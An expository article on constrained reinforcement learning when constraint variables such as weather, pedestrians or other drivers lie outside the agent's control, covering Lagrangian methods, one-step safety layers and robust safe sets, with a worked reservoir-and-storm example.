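# Constrained reinforcement learning when some constraint variables are outside the agent's control

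## Constraints that depend on variables the agent does not set

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trying them out and receiving a numerical score. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some other quantity within a limit, such as a robot's distance from the people around it or the water level behind a dam. Often the agent controls only some of the variables that determine this quantity. A robot chooses its own path, but its distance from a person also depends on where that person walks. Similarly, the water level behind a dam depends on rainfall as well as on how the operator sets the gates.

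A constraint that depends on variables the agent does not set may be hard, or even impossible, to guarantee. The difficulty depends on whether the constraint must hold at every moment or only on average, and on how those variables behave.

### States, actions, rewards and costs

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s, which includes everything that affects what can happen next. The agent takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r(s, a), which is higher for better outcomes. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The aim is usually to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

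A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has, besides the reward, a cost c(s, a) and a budget ξ for that cost. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give one of the most popular versions:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γ_cᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξ

Here E is the average over all the runs that the policy could produce, and γ_c is a separate discount factor for the cost. A state-wise constraint has a different form:

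k(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t

The constraint function k is positive exactly when the state violates the constraint. The tutorial *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that k not be positive at any future step, over an infinite horizon. In stochastic settings, one of Wachi and colleagues' formulations requires the constraint to hold at each step with probability 1.

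A CMDP budget limits an average over many runs, so a policy can far exceed the limit in a few runs and still comply. A state-wise constraint must hold at every step of every run.

Suppose that each collision has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.01, leaving discounting aside. A policy that collides once in every hundred runs is then within its budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a constraint soft, since the agent may enter a very high-cost state as long as it does so rarely enough. Meeting a constraint only on average can be undesirable even when safety is not at stake. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) gives the example of a robot with a minimum speed, which can meet that minimum on average by alternating between fast and slow movement, although its designer would prefer a steady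 pace.

The two definitions coincide when the budget is zero, provided that the cost is positive wherever k is positive. Costs are never negative, so their average total can be zero only if the agent practically never incurs one. With any larger budget the definitions differ, and they differ more when the weather or another person determines part of the state. A budget counts a rare storm only in proportion to its probability, whereas a state-wise constraint must hold in every storm the model allows, however rare. Defining a state-wise problem therefore includes deciding which conditions the model allows.

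It is often easier to use the safety margin h = −k, which is the room left before a violation. The constraint holds when h ≥ 0. Notation varies, and in the tutorial on feasibility theory h is the constraint function itself, which has the opposite sign.

### Which variables the constraint contains

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) splits the state in two so that a robot controller can work among moving people and objects. The agent's actions directly drive the controlled variables q, such as the robot's position, but do not directly set the uncontrolled variables z, such as the position of a nearby person. A constraint takes the form k(q, z) ≤ 0. In the paper's simplest example, a robot must stay at least a distance η from an obstacle, which gives k(q, z) = η − ‖q − z‖, where ‖q − z‖ is the distance between the two.

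If k depends only on q, the constraint is controllable. *Robot Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Tateo and colleagues, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the same controller, assumes that all constraints are of this kind. This assumption can hold even when a task includes many things that the agent does not control. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition between robot arms that strike a puck across a table. The robot observes the puck and, where there is an opponent, the opponent's mallet, but neither appears in any of the 35 safety limits. Fourteen of these limits apply to the positions of the robot's joints, 14 to the joints' velocities, five to where the robot's mallet may be and two to the height of the elbow and wrist.

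If k depends on both q and z, the constraint is partially controllable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the air-hockey method to this case. A robot delivers a cup of water to a person who is looking at a phone and ignoring the robot, and several points on the robot must each keep a minimum distance from the person's body. The person's pose is part of z. Sometimes z also determines the minimum distance. In the survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, a car merges onto a highway, where a small gap between cars is acceptable in good weather and slow, dense traffic, but a larger one is needed in bad weather and fast, sparse traffic. The constraint is D(z) − gap ≤ 0, where the gap depends on the other cars' positions and the required distance D depends on the weather.

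If k depends only on z, no action changes its value. For example, the weather alone determines whether the day's rainfall stays below 50 millimetres, so no policy is better than any other at satisfying that constraint.

The formula for k does not fully determine which case applies, because z may also affect how q moves. The 2021 paper therefore makes a second assumption, that the agent can work out the action that produces whatever velocity or acceleration of q it wants. Without that assumption, a drone flying in wind may not fully control whether it stays inside a fence. The rule includes only the drone's position, but whether it holds a moment later also depends on the wind. In practice, a constraint is partially controllable if its value at the next step depends on something the agent does not set, whether z appears in the rule itself or affects how q moves.

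### How the uncontrolled variables behave

To say that a variable belongs to z is to say nothing yet about how it moves. An exogenous variable moves without any regard to what the agent does. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a factorisation of the transition probabilities, which in terms of q and z reads:

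P(q′, z′ | q, z, a) = P(z′ | z) · P(q′ | q, z, a)

The factor for z′ contains neither q nor a, but the factor for q′ may contain z, so z can affect q but not the reverse. The paper's example is a mobile-phone network whose operator tunes its settings to keep users from having low bandwidth. The number of customers, their locations and the state of the atmosphere also affect bandwidth, but they don't depend on the settings.

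Dietterich and colleagues wanted to speed up learning, and the factorisation helps a good deal with rewards. They prove that if the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on z and a remainder, any policy that is optimal for the remainder is optimal for the whole problem, so the agent can drop the first part. The agent cannot drop the z term from a constraint in the same way. In k = q + z − 100, for example, the z term is also separate, but a larger z leaves less room for q, so an agent that ignored z would not know how large q could be.

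Treating a variable as exogenous is a modelling assumption, and it may be only approximately true. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) treat the net natural inflow to a reservoir as exogenous. They acknowledge in a footnote that evaporation depends on the water's surface area, which can depend on the water level and therefore on past releases. They keep the assumption for reservoirs where the walls are nearly vertical, so the surface area hardly changes, and where evaporation is small compared with the flow from tributaries. This seems reasonable if someone checks that the reservoir meets these conditions.

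A reactive variable responds to the agent. When a car signals to merge, the driver behind may brake to let it in or accelerate to block it, so the next position of that driver's car depends on the merging car's action. The probability of z′ is then P(z′ | q, z, a), and the factorisation above fails.

An adversarial variable is controlled by someone who is trying to make the agent fail, such as a pursuer who steers at a robot to hit it. The same object can be exogenous in one setting and adversarial in another. In the qualifying round of the air-hockey competition, the opponent's mallet was exogenous because it followed a predictable pattern while the robot tried to score. In the tournament, another team's agent moved the mallet and played to win. That agent was trying to score goals, not to make the robot violate its joint limits, so it was adversarial only with respect to the score.

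Planning for the worst case can blur this distinction, because the designer may treat rain as if an enemy chose the worst permissible amount each day. The rain is still exogenous. The designer only requires the plan to work for any amount within the stated bounds, and that requirement reduces reward whether or not an enemy exists.

### Influence without direct control

The definitions of q and z depend on what the agent controls directly. An air-hockey robot sends commands to its own joints fifty times a second, but it cannot send commands to the puck, which slides freely, bounces off a wall or is hit by a mallet. The puck therefore belongs to z. It is not exogenous, however, because the robot plays the game by hitting the puck to change its course.

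A constraint on z alone is permanently outside the agent's control only if z is exogenous, as one of the competition's qualifying tasks shows. The robot had to dribble a puck from near the edge of the table to a good hitting position while keeping it in the robot's own half. As stated, this constraint depends only on z, here the puck's position, so by the rule for such constraints no action should be able to change its value. That is true at any single instant, but over several steps the robot can change the value by getting the mallet to the right place in time.

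The distinction also affects what an agent can learn from past data. An exogenous variable behaves the same way under every policy, so an agent can learn its pattern just by observing it. Maran and colleagues use this property to prove faster learning. A reactive variable may behave differently under a new policy, so past data may not predict its behavior. For example, drivers who made room for a timid car may not do so for a pushy one, so a policy that relies on drivers making room can change the behavior it learned from.

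### What other fields call these variables

Several fields have studied uncontrolled variables under their own names. Some names refer to a lasting condition, which is part of the state z, and others refer to the environment's move at a single step, written d.

| Name | Field | Meaning in terms of q, z and d |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous state | Reinforcement-learning theory | A z whose motion depends on neither q nor a |
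| Disturbance | Control theory | A move d, from a stated set or distribution |
| Uncontrollable event | Supervisory control of discrete event systems | A move d that either occurs or does not, such as a machine breaking down |
| Directly uncontrollable state | Robot learning | Any z, including one that the agent can influence |

The matches are not exact. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) uses "exogenous" more narrowly, for factors that evolve independently of the actions and have no influence on the reward. A good learner should ignore these factors, whereas an agent that ignores an exogenous variable in a constraint risks violating the constraint. The 2024 controller paper by Liu and colleagues uses "disturbance" broadly, for a bounded term in the equations of motion that covers both outside forces and errors in the designer's model,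 so some of what appears to come from the environment is actually model error.

The concept of uncontrollable events comes from the study of systems that move between discrete states. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022) applies it to reinforcement learning, treating these events as actions that occur in the system but that the agent cannot choose. The task specifications must account for these actions before training starts.

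### A reservoir with storms

A small example contains most of the difficulty. An operator, who is the agent, manages a reservoir with a capacity of 100 units of water and decides each day how much to release. The level l changes from one day to the next by the balance that Maran and colleagues also use:

l′ = l + inflow − release

The remaining rules, with figures invented for easy arithmetic, are these:

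- The level must satisfy l ≤ 100 every day.
- The operator can release at most 10 units a day.
- During a storm the inflow is at most 16 units a day, and a storm lasts at most three days.
- At least three dry days follow every storm, and the inflow on a dry day is at most 4 units.

The level is the controlled variable q. The weather is the uncontrolled variable z, which consists of whether there is a storm and how many days the current spell has lasted. The daily inflow is the disturbance d. The weather is exogenous because releases do not affect it.

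The constraint function is k = l − 100, and the safety margin h = 100 − l is the empty space behind the dam. The formula for k includes only the level, but tomorrow's level depends partly on an inflow that the operator did not choose, so the constraint is partially controllable. It is also state-wise, so one day of overflow violates it even if the average level over the year is low. The rules set bounds on the inflow but include no probabilities for it and no start date for the first storm.

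## Where standard safe-learning methods rely on control

A CMDP can include causes of cost that the agent does not control, such as a storm that arrives whatever the operator does, because its transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) can take any form. Assumptions about control come from particular algorithms and their guarantees. Methods that enforce a budget generally need some policy to meet it, and they must be able to reach that policy through small changes in behavior. Methods that correct actions one at a time need an action that lowers the constraint value immediately.

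### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method is a common way to solve a CMDP. In the version that Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe, the agent trains on a penalised reward:

r(s, a) − λ c(s, a)

The number λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost, measured in reward. Training repeats three steps:

1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward.
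2. Run the policy and estimate its expected total cost, J_c.
3. Update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − ξ)).

Here ξ is the constraint limit and η is a small step size. λ rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it, but never goes below zero. The policy changes faster than λ, so it has time to adapt to each value of λ.

Tessler and colleagues prove that this process ends within the budget if every local minimum of the cost (a policy whose cost no small change would reduce) is within the budget. They give the example of a robot with a limit on its average motor torque, which it can always satisfy by applying no torque. A robot that must avoid people has no equivalent option, because someone can walk into it even when it stands still.

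The assumption can also fail when a safe policy exists but is hard to learn. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests that Lagrangian training may get stuck when the constraint forces a robot to take a detour, because the task and the constraint then conflict.

### Slater's condition and the duality gap

Slater's condition holds if some policy has an expected cost strictly below ξ. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, under this condition and with bounded rewards, the Lagrangian dual, which replaces the constraint with a weighted penalty on cost, has the same optimal value as the constrained problem.

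Let J_r be a policy's expected total reward, and let d(λ) be the highest value of J_r − λ(J_c − ξ) that any policy achieves, with λ ≥ 0. For a policy within the budget (J_c ≤ ξ), the term −λ(J_c − ξ) is zero or positive, so d(λ) is never lower than the best reward available within the budget. The duality gap is the difference between that best reward and the lowest value of d(λ). If the gap is zero, d(λ) equals the best reward at the right choice of λ.

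The proof represents a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies can be achieved by some third policy, and reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Neither fact depends on how much the agent controls, so the result holds even if the weather determines most of the cost. The result can fail if the transition probabilities are the worst case from a set rather than fixed.

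The amount of room to spare also matters. Suppose that a policy π̂ has an expected cost below the budget by an amount m. At the right price λ*, its score J_r(π̂) + λ*m cannot exceed the best constrained reward J_r*, which gives:

λ* ≤ (J_r* − J_r(π̂)) / m

This limit on the multiplier grows as m shrinks. Paternain and colleagues also give an upper bound on the number of multiplier updates needed, and this bound grows with the square of the distance between the starting multiplier and λ*. Training may therefore be slow when uncontrolled variables use up most of the budget, even if a compliant policy exists.

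The theorem guarantees that the right multiplier λ exists, but not that training will find it. Calculating d(λ) requires the best policy for each λ, and reinforcement learning usually finds only an approximation. Paternain and colleagues ran a small test in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge 99% of the time. The gap vanished when they computed the best route for each λ exactly, but closed more slowly when they used a single learning step. A neural network also cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can closely approximate any policy, but they acknowledge that most networks in use are more limited because they output only the mean of an action and sometimes its variance.

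Even with the right Lagrange multiplier, several policies can tie for the best score, and some may exceed the constraint limit. Training may end on one of those.

A zero budget never satisfies Slater's condition, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy can keep its cost strictly below the budget. The update rule also never lowers λ, since J_c − 0 is never negative. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that Lagrangian methods perform poorly in this case, producing unsafe policies when the penalty is small and overcautious ones when it is large. This is a problem for state-wise safety, which calls for a zero budget.

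### When storms use up the budget

In another invented example, a storm can bring more water into a different reservoir than its gates can release. The cost is 1 for an episode with an overflow and 0 otherwise. Storms occur in 20% of episodes, and the reservoir then overflows with probability 0.3 even under the best policy. In calm episodes the operator can always prevent an overflow, so the lowest achievable expected cost is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

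Suppose the designer sets a budget of 0.05. No policy can meet it, so J_c − ξ is at least 0.01 and λ rises by at least 0.01η at every update. This continues without limit, even if the policy gets close to the lowest possible cost. Eventually the agent will give up any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in the chance of an overflow.

The path of λ also shows whether the policies met the budget on average. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_c − ξ), so adding up K updates gives:

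average cost − ξ ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

If λ grows more slowly than the number of updates, the right-hand side goes to zero and the long-run average meets the budget. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of this for costs measured from noisy episodes, and notes that the result does not limit how many episodes contain a violation. In the storm example, λ grows at least in proportion to K, so the guarantee does not apply.

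But a rising λ does not prove that the budget is impossible to meet. The same paper gives a one-step problem in which λ grows without limit because the agent's learned cost model does not register an unsafe action as unsafe. Raising λ then gives the agent no reason to stop taking that action. A designer who sees λ climbing would need to check both the budget and the cost model before deciding which to change.

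Very large penalties can also disrupt learning. In an experiment from *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the multiplier on an unsatisfied constraint kept growing until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. Normalising the multipliers kept training stable while the agent took a long time to find a compliant policy. In the storm example no policy complies, so normalisation would prevent the collapse but leave the constraint unsatisfied.

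Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a 2017 algorithm, has a different problem when the budget is impossible to meet. As Wagner and colleagues describe it, each update searches for the best policy that is close to the current one and within the budget. If there is none, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as much as possible and ignores reward. With a budget of 0.05, every update in the storm example would be a recovery step, barring errors in the cost estimate.

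Recovery steps can do lasting harm even when a good policy exists. Wagner and colleagues construct a problem where the agent can reach the reward only through a state with one dangerous action and one safe one. The best policy enters that state and takes the safe action. But avoiding the state reduces cost faster, so CPO never increases the probability of entering it. Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, which leaves some room to improve reward. They prove that an idealised version, in problems with finitely many states and actions, reaches the lowest achievable cost and then the best reward possible at that cost. The proof does not require the lowest cost to be zero, so in the storm example this version would settle at 0.06. The practical algorithm relies on approximations and has weaker guarantees.

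Raising the budget to 0.10 makes the problem feasible but also permits avoidable overflows. The best policy uses 0.06, which leaves 0.04. Calm episodes make up 80% of the total, so the policy could use the remainder by letting 0.04 / 0.8 = 5% of them overflow, even though the operator could prevent all of these overflows. It could instead let the overflow rate in storms rise from 30% to 50%. Training favours whichever option earns more reward, for example by keeping more water to generate electricity.

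The meaning of the budget also depends on the weather, which the operator does not choose:

| Episodes with a storm | Lowest achievable cost | Avoidable overflows that a budget of 0.10 permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 | 7.8% of calm episodes |
| 20% | 0.06 | 5% of calm episodes |
| 40% | 0.12 | None, because no policy meets the budget |

If a safety budget averages over all weather, the agent can be more careless in calm weather when a year has few storms, but it cannot meet the budget in a year with many. A budget that averages over a language model's prompts has the same weakness, since users choose the prompts.

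The designer could instead set a separate budget for each kind of weather, such as 0.32 for storms and 0.01 for calm episodes, each with its own multiplier. This should work well when the weather is exogenous. Separate budgets are less reliable for a reactive variable, because the agent might move episodes into the category with the looser budget. For example, a car with a looser budget for encounters with aggressive drivers could provoke more of those encounters.

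### Separating bad luck from bad decisions

An overflow incurs the same penalty whether or not the operator could have prevented it. Policy-gradient methods, which Tessler and colleagues use, make an action more likely when the rewards that follow it, minus penalties, are high, and less likely when they are low. If an unavoidable overflow ends an episode, its penalty counts against the sensible releases before it.

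This bad luck averages out over enough episodes, but that can take many. If the true cost is 0.10, an estimate from 100 episodes has a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100) = 0.03. This policy and the best possible one differ by only 0.04, so estimates from a single batch can easily put them in the wrong order. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 900 episodes. A high λ makes the problem worse because it multiplies the noise in the penalty as well as the signal.

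An agent that observes the weather can learn how much cost to expect in a storm and judge its actions against that expectation, but rare costs are hard to learn. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) studied navigation tasks with infrequent costs and found that agents underestimated those costs early in training and exceeded their cost limits. They conclude that this bias was the main bottleneck. Infrequent costs cause this problem even when hazards are fixed, and uncontrolled variables make it worse when dangerous conditions are rare.

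One response is to give the agent feedback more often. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) constrains how far a robot intrudes into the areas where pedestrians may soon be, instead of constraining its collision rate. The robot then gets feedback from near misses, which are much more common than collisions.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Seeing Before Colliding* that the multiplier λ grows only after the agent has exceeded its budget. λ also changes only between batches of episodes, so any reaction to a pedestrian who steps into the road has to come from the policy itself.

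### Correcting one action at a time

Some methods check each action before the agent takes it. One example is the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018), which Wachi and colleagues list among the methods for constraints that must hold at every step. A simple version of the idea, known as one-step projection, chooses the action a closest to the policy's proposal a_π that keeps the next constraint value from being positive:

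minimise ‖a − a_π‖² subject to k + b + g·a ≤ 0

Here k is the current constraint value, b is the change expected over one step if the agent applies no control, and g is the effect of each unit of action on k. A pedestrian who walks towards a robot makes b positive. If the proposed action meets the condition, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise, with one constraint and no limits on the action, the solution is:

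a = a_π − (k + b + g·a_π) g / ‖g‖²

The formula divides by ‖g‖², so no correction exists when g is zero, meaning the action has no effect on k within one step. Even when g is not zero, the correction may be larger than the motors, brakes or gates can deliver. A one-step method therefore needs an action that lowers k within that step by enough to offset the effect of the uncontrolled variables.

Braking shows how weak this immediate effect can be. A car travelling at 15 metres per second is 10 metres from a stationary pedestrian, and a safety layer checks where it will be a tenth of a second later. The car will then be about 8.5 metres away, so the layer lets it continue without braking. Full braking at 7 metres per second squared would change that position by only 3.5 centimetres. But the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so a collision is already unavoidable unless the car can steer away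 or the pedestrian moves.

The reservoir with three-day storms has the same problem, and there the violation is avoidable. Suppose the level is 80 when a storm begins, the inflow is 16 units a day, and the policy proposes to release nothing on the first day. The level would rise to 96, which is below the capacity of 100, so the safety layer makes no change. On the second day, preventing an overflow would require releasing at least 12 units, but the gates can release only 10, so the level reaches 102. If the operator had released 10 units every day, the level would have been 86, 92 and 98.

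| | Start | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing on day 1, then 10 a day | 80 | 96 | 102 | 108 |
| Release 10 every day | 80 | 86 | 92 | 98 |

The safety layer predicted each next level correctly but failed because a safe next step does not guarantee that another will be available afterwards. Avoiding this failure requires knowing the robust safe set, the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever.

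The developers of the air-hockey controller describe the same limit in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). They expected that extending their method to uncontrolled variables, as Liu and colleagues later did, would keep the agent safe at each step but not over the long term. Their example is an animal that avoids each predator individually while the group works together to trap it.

One-step correction can still help when hazards move. *DiffCVaR* (2026) compares its method with 12 others on a simulated wheeled robot among 20 moving obstacles. Controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step generally performed poorly, because the problem can have no solution when the obstacles do not move out of the robot's way. Adding a safety filter to a policy after training raised its success rate, but building the safety calculation into training worked better. This fits the reservoir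 example, where the policy needed to learn to release water before the filter would intervene.

### Recent tests with moving hazards

Li and colleagues tested several standard methods in simulated traffic where other vehicles react to the agent's car. The car had to overtake on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, and turn left and then change lanes at a T-junction. Colliding, leaving the road or driving in the wrong direction incurred a cost of 10, and the budget was 0.01. Ignoring discounting, that permits one such event per thousand episodes.

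Each method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes per scenario. CPPOPID and SACLag are Lagrangian methods, and CPPOPID uses a controller that adjusts λ more responsively. CAL makes cautious estimates of cost, ORAC also explores actions that might bring high reward at low cost, and COX-Q is the authors' own method, which limits the cost of exploration. The numbers of collisions were:

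| Scenario | CPPOPID | SACLag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

Even the lowest figure, 12 collisions in 2,000 episodes, is six times the rate of one in a thousand. A low collision count may also come from driving too cautiously. ORAC had slightly fewer collisions than COX-Q when overtaking, but it ran out of time in 887 episodes, while COX-Q never did.

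These results do not show how much of the difficulty came from the other vehicles. Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. CPPOPID also belongs to a family of methods that needs more data, so it may have done better with longer training. Overtaking was the hardest scenario for every method, which Li and colleagues attribute to the simulator, where other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. Some of the collisions in that scenario may have been unavoidable.

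Lagrangian methods can meet their budgets reliably in other settings. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs each and a budget of 25 per episode. The task descriptions include a moving goal but no moving hazards. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used Lagrangian method, met the budget in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but earned the highest reward of any safe method in only two. P3O, which raises its penalty progressively, earned the highest reward in eight but met the budget in only 71%.

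Standard methods can fail even when the hazards are fixed, however. Tetteh and Fleming tested a racing car on a track with eight concrete barricades and a cost budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 55.8 and CPO 36.1, and both earned almost no reward. Ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, also earned almost nothing, so the task seems to have been too hard to learn from its reward alone. The low reward is therefore weak evidence for Tetteh and Fleming's claim that such methods give up reward to satisfy the constraint.

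Safety-Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks, allows a rough comparison of fixed and moving obstacles. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the Goal task, which has only fixed obstacles, as the simplest in the set, and the Button task, which also has moving ones, as the hardest. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results for two new methods with a cost limit of 25. On a Goal task, both earned rewards of about 18, with costs of 30.3 and 23.3. On a Button task, one earned 0.8 with a cost of 58.8, and the other earned −1.6 with a cost of 4.0. But the Button task also required the agent to press the right button, and it used a car, which is harder to steer than the robot in the Goal task. The moving obstacles may therefore explain only part of the difference.

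*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests what happens when the uncontrolled variables behave differently after training. Its robot adjusts λ using the average cost of its worst episodes rather than of all episodes. In the storm example, the worst 10% of episodes under the best policy have an average cost of 0.6, compared with 0.06 overall, so rare bad conditions affect this measure much more. When pedestrians moved in unfamiliar ways, the robot's collision rate was 5.44 to 6.64 percentage points lower than with the comparison methods. The robot also used forecasts that adapt to prediction errors, so the new cost measure may not explain the whole improvement.

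## Finding the states from which safety can be guaranteed

In the reservoir example, the one-step safety layer let the level reach 96 on the first day of a storm. That level satisfied the constraint l ≤ 100, but the operator could no longer rule out an overflow.

To guarantee safety, the agent must stay in the robust safe set, which contains the states from which some policy satisfies the constraint forever under every admissible disturbance. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) call this the maximal robust invariant set in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*. It is contained in the set of states where the constraint currently holds (h ≥ 0), and is usually smaller. If the constraint holds in a state outside the robust safe set, some sequence of disturbances will still lead to a violation whatever the agent does.

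### The worst margin from now on

Let x be the full state, including both q and z, and let u be the agent's action, as control engineers usually write it. The next state is f(x, u, d), where d is the disturbance. V(x) is the smallest safety margin that will ever occur from x onwards, if the agent acts as well as it can and the disturbances are as bad as the model allows. It satisfies this recursion:

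V(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out:

- V(f(x, u, d)) is the worst margin from the next state onwards.
- The minimum over d takes the disturbance that does the most harm after action u.
- The maximum over u takes the action whose worst outcome is least bad.
- The outer minimum includes today's margin h(x), because a single violation makes the whole run unsafe.

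The robust safe set contains exactly the states with V(x) ≥ 0.

The recursion has more than one solution. For example, if h never falls below −1000, a function that equals −1000 everywhere also satisfies it. The correct V is the largest solution. We can find it by starting with V₀ = h and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the recursion. After n rounds, Vₙ(x) is the worst margin over the next n steps. Each round adds a step, which can lower the worst margin but never raise it. If there are finitely many states, the values stop changing after finitely many rounds.

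The same calculation works on sets instead of numbers. It starts with every state that satisfies the constraint now and removes each state where every available action has some disturbance that leads out of the set. Removing these states can leave others without a safe action, so the calculation repeats this step on the smaller set until no more states are removed. The remaining states form the robust safe set.

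Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time version of this calculation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find the unsafe states, from which a disturbance can force a failure within a chosen period despite the best control. All other states are safe for that period. In the paper's example, two aircraft fail if they come within five miles of each other horizontally. The unsafe region also includes positions where they are further apart but one aircraft can no longer guarantee that they will stay five miles apart.

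### Solving the reservoir

On a storm day, full release still leaves a rise of up to 6 units. On a dry day, full release lowers the level by at least 6. The highest safe level therefore depends on what the weather may do next, and each round of removal gives the following values:

| Weather at the start of the day | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
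| A storm of up to three days may begin | 100 | 94 | 88 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Up to two more storm days | 100 | 94 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Up to one more storm day | 100 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Three dry days are certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two dry days are certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| One dry day is certain | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 88 | 88 |

The first round removes every level above 94 wherever a storm day may follow, because 94 + 6 = 100. The second removes levels from which one storm day could lead to a level removed in the first. By the third round, the limit at the start of a storm has fallen to 82. The later rounds extend this limit back into the dry spell, when the operator has to make room for the next storm, and a sixth round changes nothing.

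We can check the result by hand. From 82, the worst storm raises the level to 88, 94 and then 100. The three dry days that follow remove 18 units, bringing it back to 82 before the next storm.

A safety filter can use these limits. At level 80 with a storm about to begin, the level after the first day must be at most 88. The inflow could be as much as 16, so the filter requires a release of at least 80 + 16 − 88 = 8 units. The one-step layer, which does not look as far ahead, allowed a release of zero at the same level. At level 72 or below, the filter allows any release, because even an inflow of 16 cannot push the level past 88.

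The guarantee depends on the assumed set of disturbances. If storms may last for ever, every round lowers the limit by another 6 units. After 17 rounds even an empty reservoir fails, since 17 × 6 = 102, so no level is safe. Much smaller changes can have the same effect:

| Largest storm inflow per day | Longest storm | Largest rise in one storm | Highest safe level when a storm begins |
|---|---|---|---|
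| 15 | 3 days | 15 | 85 |
| 16 | 3 days | 18 | 82 |
| 17 | 3 days | 21 | None |
| 16 | 4 days | 24 | None |

The level falls by only 18 units in three dry days. If a storm can add 21, the level may be 3 units higher at the start of each storm than at the start of the last, and even a reservoir that began empty could overflow in the 28th storm. The operator could still prevent an overflow in any single storm by starting at 79 or below. A guarantee for one storm is therefore much weaker than a permanent one, and a calculation with a short horizon would not reveal this risk.

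The designer has to use rainfall records, not computation, to confirm that real storms stay below 16 units a day. A designer who is unsure whether the figure is 16 or 17 does not know whether any safe level exists.

### Who moves first

In the recursion, the minimum over d comes inside the maximum over u, so the environment moves after the agent and can respond to its action. This order makes no difference for the reservoir, because a release of 10 is the best defence against any inflow and an inflow of 16 is the worst for any release. The order matters when the best action depends on what the environment does.

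Suppose an agent and a hazard each choose the left or the right lane, and they collide if they choose the same one. Let h be 1 if the lanes differ and −1 if they match.

| What each side knows | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the hazard's choice | The agent takes the other lane and never collides (min over d of max over u of h = 1) |
| The hazard sees the agent's choice | The hazard can always match it (max over u of min over d of h = −1) |
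| Neither sees the other's choice | No lane is certain to be safe, but a fair coin avoids a collision half the time |

In the simultaneous case, choosing by coin flip helps if the designer limits the probability of a collision, because the agent avoids half of all collisions even if the hazard's policy takes the coin into account. It does not help if the constraint must hold in every possible run, because one of the coin's two results still leads to a collision. Li and colleagues prove more generally that any pair of random policies has the same safety value as some pair of deterministic ones, because their safety value counts the worst run that a policy could produce. For a worst-case guarantee, simultaneous choice is therefore no better for the agent than letting the hazard move second. Even under a limit on probability, the coin offers little protection over repeated encounters, since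 the chance of surviving ten of them is one in 1,024.

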